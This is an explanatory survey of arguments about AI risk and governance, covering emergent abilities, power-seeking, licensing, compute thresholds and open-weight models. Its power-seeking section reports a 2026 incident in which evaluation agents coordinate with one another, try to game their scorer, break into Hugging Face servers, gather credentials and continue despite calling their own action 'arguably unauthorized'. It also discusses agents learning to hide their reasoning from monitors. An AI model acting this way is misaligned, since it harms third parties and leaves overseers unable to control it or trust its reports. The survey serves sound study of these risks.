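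Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model writes an answer of *L* digits, gets each digit right with probability *p*, and scores a point only if the whole answer is right. If the digits are independent, its chance of a point is *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. Real digits aren't quite independent, as the three acknowledge, but the formula matched the reported jumps well. For a ten-digit answer it gives these figures:

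| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily, making about one fewer mistake in each row. Under the all-or-nothing score, it seems unable to do the task and then seems to master it within two or three steps. A short test exaggerates the effect. The weakest model here would most likely get none of 100 sums right, and a researcher could easily conclude that it had no ability to add.

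Schaeffer and his colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits, the jump in performance disappeared. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that over 92 per cent appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

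Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggested that the paper might end the worry about unpredictable abilities. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that it did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, finds that smoother metrics remove some jumps while others persist. For example, when copies of one model start training from different random numbers, some can learn a skill while others don't.

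The paper is a weak argument against extinction risk because it concerns whether people can predict AI progress and gives no reason to think that progress will stop. For some dangerous skills, an all-or-nothing score is also the right measure, since a cyberattack that fails at its last step may do little damage. But the paper supports testing for partial success, which could show a dangerous skill developing before a model has mastered it.

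### Power-seeking and the Hugging Face break-in

Safety researchers who expect capable systems to seek power argue that access, money, information and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well will tend to pursue them as means, and the argument does not assume that machines will be ambitious. They also hold that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. A commenter on von Wendt's account accepted this last point but objected that it shows only what is possible and is very little help in judging what is likely.

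An unplanned test occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, in which an agent, a model that takes a series of actions on its own, has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies the main model as an internal research model that ran with reduced safeguards. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some tasks were impossible.

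OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an internal store of software packages, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. However, they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how an agent had got its flag. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer.

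On 11 July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

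In 2023, LeCun said that people would not build unsafe AI. OpenAI, a leading AI company, has since built a model that attacked another company without being instructed to. LeCun could answer that OpenAI never meant to release the model and that better engineering would have contained it. OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity. But LeCun's claim was about what developers would do in practice.

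Mitchell's argument that a clever system would know what people want also held up poorly. In its reasoning, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then continued, "Yet goal solution." It had the information that it was exceeding its task but went ahead anyway. Bengio and Tegmark's supporters had replied to Mitchell after the debate that a system may understand people's wishes without acting on them.

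The agents also collected access and credentials as means to other ends. According to OpenAI, some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered whatever might help the group. But they showed little sign of a drive to survive. Agents recruited others to end their own runs because this would reveal something about the scorer. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. None of the published reasoning mentions a wish for lasting control over people.

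The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and examined activity from 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's systems. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say this left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

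METR's *Progress Report* (2026), based on access to unreleased models at four companies, had already reached the broader conclusion that agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, said in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* in November 2026 that significant losses of control were already happening and could spread to financial markets. Such losses fall well short of permanent human disempowerment. OpenAI shut the agents down once it noticed them, but this is only limited evidence about a system able to prevent a shutdown.

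Some sceptics objected to describing AI in human terms. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic, responded to social media users who said that a statistical system has no intentions. It argued that a company will not much care whether the system stealing its data is sentient.

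Bender's claim about understanding largely stands, because it concerned whether a model trained on text has access to meaning, and solving puzzles or stealing credentials cannot settle that. But people who inferred from it that language models could not do anything very dangerous were mistaken, since the agents carried out a complicated attack whether or not they understood it.

### Slow adoption and "AI as Normal Technology"

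Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that AI may change the world but mainly doubt that it will do so quickly. They made their full argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they object to treating AI as a separate species.

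The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on distinguishing invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own pace. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan points to a large gap between models and products and warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. A model could do very well on a medical exam years before hospitals reorganise around it, and in those years people can find its faults and write rules.

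In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". To defend against catastrophe, they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it, and they oppose licensing partly for this reason. A legal scholar reviewing the paper in Jotwell notes that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

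In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replied in 2026 that a technology can take effect gradually and still not be normal. Scott Alexander, another blogger, had made many of the same points a year earlier, as she acknowledged in a discussion of the piece. The objection is reasonable, since the speed of adoption does not determine whether people can control what they have adopted.

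In the Hugging Face incident, the model that did most of the damage had no customers, so slow adoption offered no protection against it. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and METR's tasks don't test the claim about slow adoption, because they measure what models can do, not how widely people use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology that describes how their views on safety had changed. Many security specialists blamed the break-in on carelessness, while many safety researchers saw a crisis in getting models to pursue the goals people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think known methods of control would have prevented it, but they do not consider the problem of controlling AI agents solved. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and more funding for research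 on control and for getting companies to use the results. They are cautiously optimistic that control can then keep pace with the models' capabilities.

Safety researchers are less hopeful because they expect agents to learn to reason covertly. OpenAI's response to the break-in included spending much more on monitoring its agents' written reasoning, which would help little if the agents stopped writing down what they were about to do.

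## The case against licensing and compute thresholds

Narayanan and Kapoor opposed licensing well before they described AI as a normal technology. They made their case in June 2023, a few weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. In July Jeremy Howard (2023) attacked licensing at greater length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, began the essay as a critical review of the white paper on frontier AI by Anderljung and colleagues, who had thanked him for his comments on it.

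### What researchers and governments proposed

The white paper recommended a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what developers were doing, and some way to make developers comply. Licensing was the strictest enforcement option. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and weaker measures looked inadequate. They wrote that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers excessively.

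A government could require a licence to deploy a model widely, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. It could also require a licence to develop the model at all. Rules on development are rarer, but the United States already requires a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft and requires most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens to register. The white paper's reasons for licensing development were that thieves might steal a model before its release and that a company might use a powerful model internally without ever selling it.

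Two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, went further in a 2023 legislative framework. They wanted an independent body to license developers of "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). Licensing would therefore have covered GPT-4, which was already on the market. The framework's other four parts covered legal liability for harm, national security, transparency and consumer protection, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, dates the framework to 7 September in *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) and lists it as proposed but not enacted.

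President Biden's executive order required companies to file reports but not to obtain a licence. The text in the Federal Register set a general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a lower one of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the order of the letters in DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take less than twelve days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that these thresholds applied until the Secretary of Commerce chose others.

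### How much computation a model takes

A standard estimate of training computation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model learns. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it.

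Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model, released a year later, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is 45 times as many, but still less than two fifths of the executive order's general threshold.

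A fixed threshold becomes a less accurate measure of capability as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose a government sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations because it worries about what models trained with that much computation can do. The table shows how much computation would produce the same abilities in later years, at two rates of progress.

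| Years after the government sets the threshold | If efficiency improves 3 times a year | If efficiency improves 1.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 7.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

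At the faster rate, a developer could match models at the old threshold after five years with half the computation used to train Llama 2. The slower rate comes from an example Narayanan and Kapoor gave. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image-recognition program of constant quality fell by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 a year. After five years the two columns differ by a factor of 17. It is hard to say which is more accurate for language models, because researchers have to infer efficiency by comparing models that also differ in size, data and training method, and progress may be faster for some abilities than for others.

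### Whether governments could enforce a licence

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection was that malicious people would not apply for a licence. A government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, and for ever smaller runs as training became cheaper. This would require more intrusive surveillance and more international cooperation than they thought realistic. They pointed to Falcon, then one of the best open language models, which was trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in 60 days, at a cost they estimated at under a million dollars. They conceded that licensing only the very largest models might be more feasible, but thought this would help for a few years at most.

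Falcon is weak evidence about a threshold as high as the executive order's. Even if all its chips had run at full speed for the whole 60 days, they would have performed about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than one per cent of 10<sup>26</sup>. A year later, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They estimated that the computing for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about 70 million dollars, with an optimistic assumption about the rent of newer chips. The run would take roughly 10,000 A100s a year at full speed. Few criminals could pay for that, and even fewer could hide it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives similar reasons for thinking that governments can control computing power. They can detect it, deny people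 access to it and measure it, and few companies supply the chips. The paper also has a chapter on the risks of such control.

The time limit is the stronger part of the objection. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued and efficiency also improved threefold a year, the cost of matching a 70-million-dollar model would fall below a million dollars in three years. At the slower rate in the table, it would take five years. So "a few years" is about right at either rate. But people could use those years to strengthen defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves later made resilience their main answer to catastrophe.

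Howard thought governments could not enforce limits on computation even at the start. Gaming computers use the same kind of chip that trains models, and he wrote that in 2023 more computing capacity was in use for games than for AI. Volunteers could link their machines over the internet, as they had done for earlier scientific projects, and train a model together. To stop them, a government would have to monitor personal computers. He concluded that only worldwide surveillance and the bombing of data centres could deliver the safety the white paper promised.

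Howard's argument sets the standard too high. He admitted that such a campaign would be hard to organise. A licence could also change how the largest companies behave even if it did not stop everyone else, just as tax law is worth having although some people evade it. His argument is stronger against proposals to prevent *anyone* from building a dangerous model, because they would have to work in every country.

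### Concentrated power

Howard also argued that licensing would be dangerous if it did work. No maker of a model that can do almost anything can guarantee that people will use it only for good, just as no maker of computers or pens can. To offer such a guarantee, a company must keep the model to itself and sell a restricted service. Its own staff still have the full version, which they can retrain, study and use to build the next one. If AI becomes very powerful, those few people gain an advantage over everybody else, including the governments meant to regulate them. Others will then try to get the model through bribery, theft or jobs in the companies and agencies that control it. Howard feared a return to something like feudalism, and violence when people tried to end it.

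Unlike the sceptics of the previous section, Howard argued from the possibility that AI might become the most powerful technology in history. If it turned out to be only moderately important, he thought licensing would be a shame but tolerable. His alternative was to give everyone the full model, including people who would use it to do harm. He replied that most people want to create and protect, so the defenders would outnumber the attackers and have the same tools. That is plausible for software, where one person can find a flaw and everyone can install the repair, but much less reassuring for a contagious disease, which can spread before anyone has a vaccine.

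Narayanan and Kapoor worried about a less dramatic kind of concentration they called monoculture. If thousands of products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person rejected by one employer may be rejected by all of them. A few developers would also decide what chatbots may discuss and could influence what users believe.

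High training costs would leave only a few companies at the frontier even without licensing, so licensing would add to an existing problem. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that rules can strengthen established companies. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers and recommended a waiting period before officials take jobs in the industry they regulated.

The complaints about enforcement and about power are in tension. If volunteers can train a frontier model and thieves can copy one, it is hard to see how a few firms could keep control of the technology. Both complaints can hold only if universities and open-source developers obey the law and stop publishing while criminals ignore it. That requires a threshold low enough for both groups to reach, and in 2023 a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was beyond nearly all of them. Both complaints become stronger as training gets cheaper,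 because more small developers will come under a fixed threshold and more offenders will be able to ignore it.

### Outside scrutiny

Computer-security specialists distrust "security through obscurity", the hope that a system is safe because outsiders can't see how it works. Howard and the two Princeton scientists applied this lesson to AI. Howard quoted a submission to the US government in which Stanford and Princeton researchers wrote that experts in many fields can examine open models and find weaknesses more easily. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic justified building powerful models partly by saying that safety research requires access to the best ones, which would mean that researchers outside those companies need access too.

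A developer can let outsiders examine a model without publishing it, as OpenAI did in 2026 when METR and a Redwood researcher investigated the attack on Hugging Face. But those investigators needed OpenAI's permission and worked under its conditions, whereas someone with a copy of the weights can study the model without permission and publish whatever they find. Still, no one could have learned from the weights alone what OpenAI's agents had done inside its systems. The investigators needed the company's records for that.

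### Rules on uses instead of models

Howard instead proposed regulating what people do with AI. He argued that a model is a mathematical function and cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so developing one cannot be harmful. The law does not usually punish the maker of a general tool when a customer commits a crime with it. He supported rules for high-risk applications, and wanted anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it and, in some cases, to complete safety checks and audits first. He also proposed securing the equipment that an attacker would need. Protecting every machine that prints DNA would be a lot of work, but less than restricting every computer.

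Heim and Koessler agree with much of this. They want separate rules for uses such as hiring and education, regardless of model size, and say that most duties in a complete legal framework should not depend on training computation. They disagree with Howard about a few very capable models, whose dangers a regulator cannot tie to one use in advance.

The Hugging Face attack, which happened during OpenAI's own tests, makes it harder to separate development from use. Howard could answer that running an agent with network access is already a use. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he replaced his earlier terms with "deployment" and "release", and counted a company's internal use as deployment. A rule on deployment in this sense would apply inside a laboratory and cover some of what the development licence in the white paper was meant to achieve.

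In the same essay he pointed out that a law restricting only the publication of weights would hardly affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and might help them against open competitors. OpenAI had for years published the weights of few if any significant language models and sold access to its models instead, as Google and Anthropic mostly did.

Rules on use are weakest for open models. A company that runs a chatbot can see what customers ask and close their accounts. Nobody sees what a person does with downloaded weights on a private machine, so the authorities can act only after the harm is done, and only if they can find the offender. This may be enough to deal with fraud, but it would come too late to stop an epidemic.

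### Whether computation measures danger

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was one of the white paper's 24 contributors. A year later, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She noted that Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters easily beats Falcon with 180 billion, and that Aya 23 with 8 billion beats BLOOM with 176 billion. The smaller models benefited from better data and training methods.

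She compares models by parameter count, but the thresholds are set in operations. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, nearly as many as Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Some of the small models may therefore have had few parameters but many training tokens, and the formula multiplies the two. Her broader point still holds, since better data and methods do reduce the computation that a given ability requires.

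She also complained that no government had explained why it chose 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>. When she wrote, no model in use exceeded the executive order's general threshold, so the rule did nothing about the risks of existing models. Governments also hadn't specified how to count the operations, which left loopholes. She proposed a threshold that would move each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, and an index that combined several measures of risk. Cohere, which had a commercial interest in the rules, made similar recommendations in *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay. But a moving percentage would cover the same share of models whether all of that year's models were harmless or all were dangerous.

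Heim and Koessler conceded most of the technical criticism. Training computation correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with its abilities, which correlate with risk, and none of these correlations is perfect. They called computation "a very crude proxy for risk". But a developer can calculate training computation cheaply before training begins, and a cloud company can verify it without seeing the model. More computation also costs more, so a high threshold spares small developers. Tests of dangerous abilities measure risk more directly, but they are expensive, the developer can manipulate them, and nobody can run them before the model exists.

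They therefore recommended using computation as a first filter, to identify which developers must report to the government and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards to require. They thought Hooker had misdescribed the existing rules, which mostly worked this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against using computation to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that having to register burdens a developer little, so a mistake in the threshold does little damage.

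This answer defends the executive order's reporting rule better than it defends licensing. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to write some reports, whereas under a licensing law it might have to stop work. But Hooker's criticism still applies, because even a filter fails if it lets dangerous models through. The low threshold for biology was especially doubtful. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less computation than general models and depend more on the quality of their data, and there was little evidence that more computation made them more capable.

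Critics and defenders also disagreed about how developers would respond to a threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued that one would give developers another reason to use less computation. Heim and Koessler replied to this kind of objection that, with any given method, using less computation makes a model less capable and so less risky. To stay under the threshold without making a less capable model, a developer would have to find a better method, which companies try to do anyway.

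Such improvements are a reason to lower the threshold over time, so that it keeps catching models of the same ability. But cheaper training also brings more small companies and universities above any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has a median forecast of 81 models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold that the European Union adopted. Testing all of them properly would be a large task for any agency.

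Since 2024 companies have also changed how they make models more capable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) examines models that do more computation for each answer. This might let a model below the threshold match one above it, though there are limits, and an old model might make poor use of a hundred thousand times more computation. If a rule counted this computation, the result would depend on how each customer ran the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names two more ways around a threshold. One is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The other is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further and typically takes less than one per cent of the original computation.

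Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied to critics that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most computation, so new dangers would probably appear there first. This is still a fair reason to watch the largest training runs, but it doesn't help with cheaper models that reach the same abilities a year or two later, many of which have open weights. Heim and Koessler advised counting only the main training run because later stages used so little computation. That advice also looks dated now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

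### Open weights and marginal risk

Open weights let people adapt a model to their own needs, study it and compete with its maker. They also make it hard for anyone to monitor what users do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, trace both the benefits and the risks to such properties. They proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search or closed models, already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. Applied to a person who wants to make a dangerous virus, they look like this:

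| Step | Applied to a biological attack |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Someone with no laboratory training asks an open-weight model for instructions |
| Describe the risk without open models | The person can already read scientific papers, search the web or try to trick a closed model into answering |
| Describe the existing defences | Companies that sell DNA can screen orders, and laboratory work is difficult for a beginner |
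| Give evidence of the added risk | A trial could compare beginners who have the open model with others who have only the web or a closed model |
| Judge how hard it is to defend against the added risk | Screening works wherever the instructions come from, but a machine that prints DNA might let an attacker avoid the sellers |
| State the uncertainties | Someone may fine-tune the model after the trial, and nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack |

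The method exposes the common mistake of showing that a model gives dangerous information without checking whether a search engine does too. It also shows why people reach different conclusions, since one may be thinking about the instructions and another about the difficulty of the laboratory work. Kapoor and colleagues found the risk low in some cases, but they thought the research was insufficient to say how much risk open models added in others, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

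Lack of evidence does not settle whether a developer should publish a model. Opponents of licensing usually infer from it that governments have no good reason to interfere, while supporters infer that developers should wait. The supporters' case is strongest for open weights because a developer cannot recall them after release, and because people can train away the safeguards, often at little cost. Howard accepted the second point, writing that an open model can never offer the safety guarantees of a closed one, since anybody can fine-tune it for any purpose. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) weighed the risks of publication against its benefits and considered other ways to obtain those benefits.

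Both properties affect how to measure marginal risk. An open model may add risk even if it is no more capable than a closed one, because the closed model refuses some requests and its owner can ban users. The 2026 framework cites the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past its safeguards. A fair test would therefore examine the model after a determined user has removed its safeguards.

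The baseline for comparison also changes with every release. If each new open model increases the existing risk by a tenth, each may look acceptable compared with the one before, but ten of them would raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level. The 2026 framework recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. That would catch a sudden jump, but a regulator worried about gradual growth would also need to compare new models with a fixed baseline.

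## How open-source advocates organised in 2023

While Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote essays against licensing, the developers, companies and non-profits that published models and data began to lobby together. They started with the European Union's AI Act, which was first drafted before ChatGPT's release and was still under negotiation in 2023. The Act was meant to regulate AI systems according to their risk. Open Future, a European think tank, complained in *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) that neither the European Commission's proposal nor the member states' version treated open-source AI as a separate category. The European Parliament was preparing to add duties for foundation models, which are large models that other developers adapt to many tasks.

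### From Brussels to Congress

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for training image models, sent *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* on 28 April 2023, more than two weeks before Sam Altman called for AI licensing at a US Senate hearing. It also published a summary, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023). The letter's supporters included the European AI laboratory network ELLIS, the German AI Association, with more than 400 member companies, and well-known researchers such as Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter.

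LAION asked lawmakers to exempt open-source models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed models sold as a service, and to set duties in proportion to each model's risk. It also asked for public supercomputers on which European researchers could study large open models, with secure testing for the highest-risk systems. It warned that Europe would otherwise depend on a few foreign companies.

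LAION asked for more in *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, which it introduced on 21 September in *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023). LAION called open models "inherently safer" than closed ones, and wanted the law to favour them and to regulate mainly the applications that people build on them. LeCun was among the new supporters.

Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made the case for open source to the US House science committee on 22 June, five weeks after Altman's hearing. The *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023) was more cautious than LAION's second letter. He conceded that open systems can attract malicious users, and described an "ethical openness" in which a developer documents a model and may limit who can download it. He asked Congress for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes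 technical standards, and for a national computing resource for researchers. He also thought that developers should document both open and closed systems in detail.

Delangue cited two pieces of evidence that openness helps safety. University of Maryland researchers had used a model published by Meta to develop a watermark for AI-written text. And in a Stanford study of developers' compliance with the draft AI Act, only BigScience, a project Hugging Face supported, scored above 75 per cent. Anthropic scored below 25 per cent. But some of the draft duties concerned disclosure, and an open project would do well on those whether or not its model was safe.

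Delangue called open-source AI "extremely aligned with the American values and interests" in his opening statement, according to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned*. LAION had told Europeans that open-source AI would free them from dependence on foreign firms. Both claims are plausible, but a published model is equally available to a country's rivals, and this later became one of the main American arguments for restricting releases.

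### Llama 2 and its opponents

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, free for research and most commercial use. With it, Meta published a list of about a hundred supporters who endorsed a three-sentence statement that "responsible and open innovation" brings scrutiny and trust (Meta, 2023). They included Andreessen and six colleagues from his firm, Andreessen Horowitz; managers at the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm; professors from several continents; and the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI.

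Although the supporters did not address a government or ask for a law, Meta had shown legislators that restricting open models would meet opposition from many industries and countries. It had also released a strong model that it could not take back, while legislators were still discussing licences. Meta counted more than 150,000 download requests in the first week. The supporters endorsed opening only "today's Llama models", which left Meta free to keep later models closed.

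Meta (2023) argued in its announcement that outside developers would find and fix problems quickly, and said its own teams would learn from how others used the models. Its preferred partner for the release was Microsoft, whose president was asking for licensing at the time.

A week later Fortune (2023) objected that users could remove any safeguards Meta put in place. On 29 September protesters led by Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office to demand that it stop publishing model weights, which they called "irreversible proliferation". Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so the protesters had a better case against the precedent it set for later models than against Llama 2 itself.

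Some open-source advocates complained instead that Llama 2 was not open source. OpenUK (2023), a British industry body that backed the release, noted that the licence required users to follow an acceptable use policy and required any product with more than 700 million users to get a separate licence from Meta. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected within days because its definition does not allow a licence to exclude particular users or purposes. Meta had also published the weights and some code but not the training data, whereas LAION's April letter had counted open data as part of an open-source release. The user limit affected only a handful of very large companies, which were Meta's main competitors.

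### The joint paper on the AI Act

On 26 July, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future published a paper for the officials and legislators negotiating the final text of the EU AI Act, according to Akin Gump's *Technology Organizations Address Open-Source Development in EU AI Act* (2023). Microsoft owns GitHub, a site where programmers share code. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open language model, and it was not a legal entity for nearly three years.

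EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* is the most detailed of the texts from that year. The six organisations explained which of the Parliament's proposed duties a volunteer project could not carry out:

- A quality management system requires a definite product and staff who know the law.
- Only the owner of a computing cluster can measure how much energy a training run uses, and volunteers usually borrow theirs.
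- A loose group of contributors has nobody who can promise to keep documents for ten years.

The organisations made five requests. They wanted the law to define an AI component and to make clear that developing open components together and posting them in a public repository does not create legal duties. They also asked for a European AI Office that would consult open-source developers, and for permission to test research systems in real conditions. Finally, they wanted two levels of duties for foundation models. Every foundation model on the market or in service would need documentation, data governance and a risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or exceeded a threshold set by the AI Office. The organisations wanted a threshold because it would spare small projects, although Howard and others were attacking thresholds at the time.

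Open-source advocates also appealed to people worried about present harms. A journalist had found that Lensa, an app that turns photographs into portraits, produced sexualised pictures of women. The app used a model trained on a public LAION dataset, so she could search the data for images that contributed to this. With a closed model, she could have shown the bias but probably not its source. The example both supports and weakens LAION's case, because LAION had published the data that helped cause the harm.

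### The Mozilla statement

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October, the day after Biden signed his executive order and the day before the Bletchley Park summit. More than 1,500 people signed it within about a week, and the total later reached 1,821.

The signatories included three prominent critics of the AI industry. Amba Kak led the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had exposed racial and gender bias in face analysis. Abeba Birhane had examined LAION's datasets and documented hateful material in them. Other signatories included LeCun, Nelson, Raji, Narayanan, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the serving French digital minister, and Cedric O, a former French digital minister who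 was then at Mistral. Stefano Maffulli, head of the Open Source Initiative, signed three months after his organisation rejected Meta's licence.

The statement's wording let groups with different priorities sign it. The signatories wanted to reduce "current and future harms", so they did not have to decide which mattered more. They rejected the idea that tight proprietary control was "the only path" to safety, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst". This was easy to sign because hardly anyone had made that claim, and the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues had not. The aims also offered something to each group: independent research and public scrutiny for critics, monitoring tools for regulators, and lower barriers to entry for new companies.

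They warned against "the wrong kind of regulation" without describing it. They took no position on licensing, thresholds or liability, or on whether a developer should ever withhold a dangerous model's weights, and they acknowledged having different views on how developers should manage and release open models. They also left "open" undefined and wrote that debate over its meaning should not slow them down. They did not mention the workers who label data or the artists whose pictures train the models, both central to the ethics scholars' complaints.

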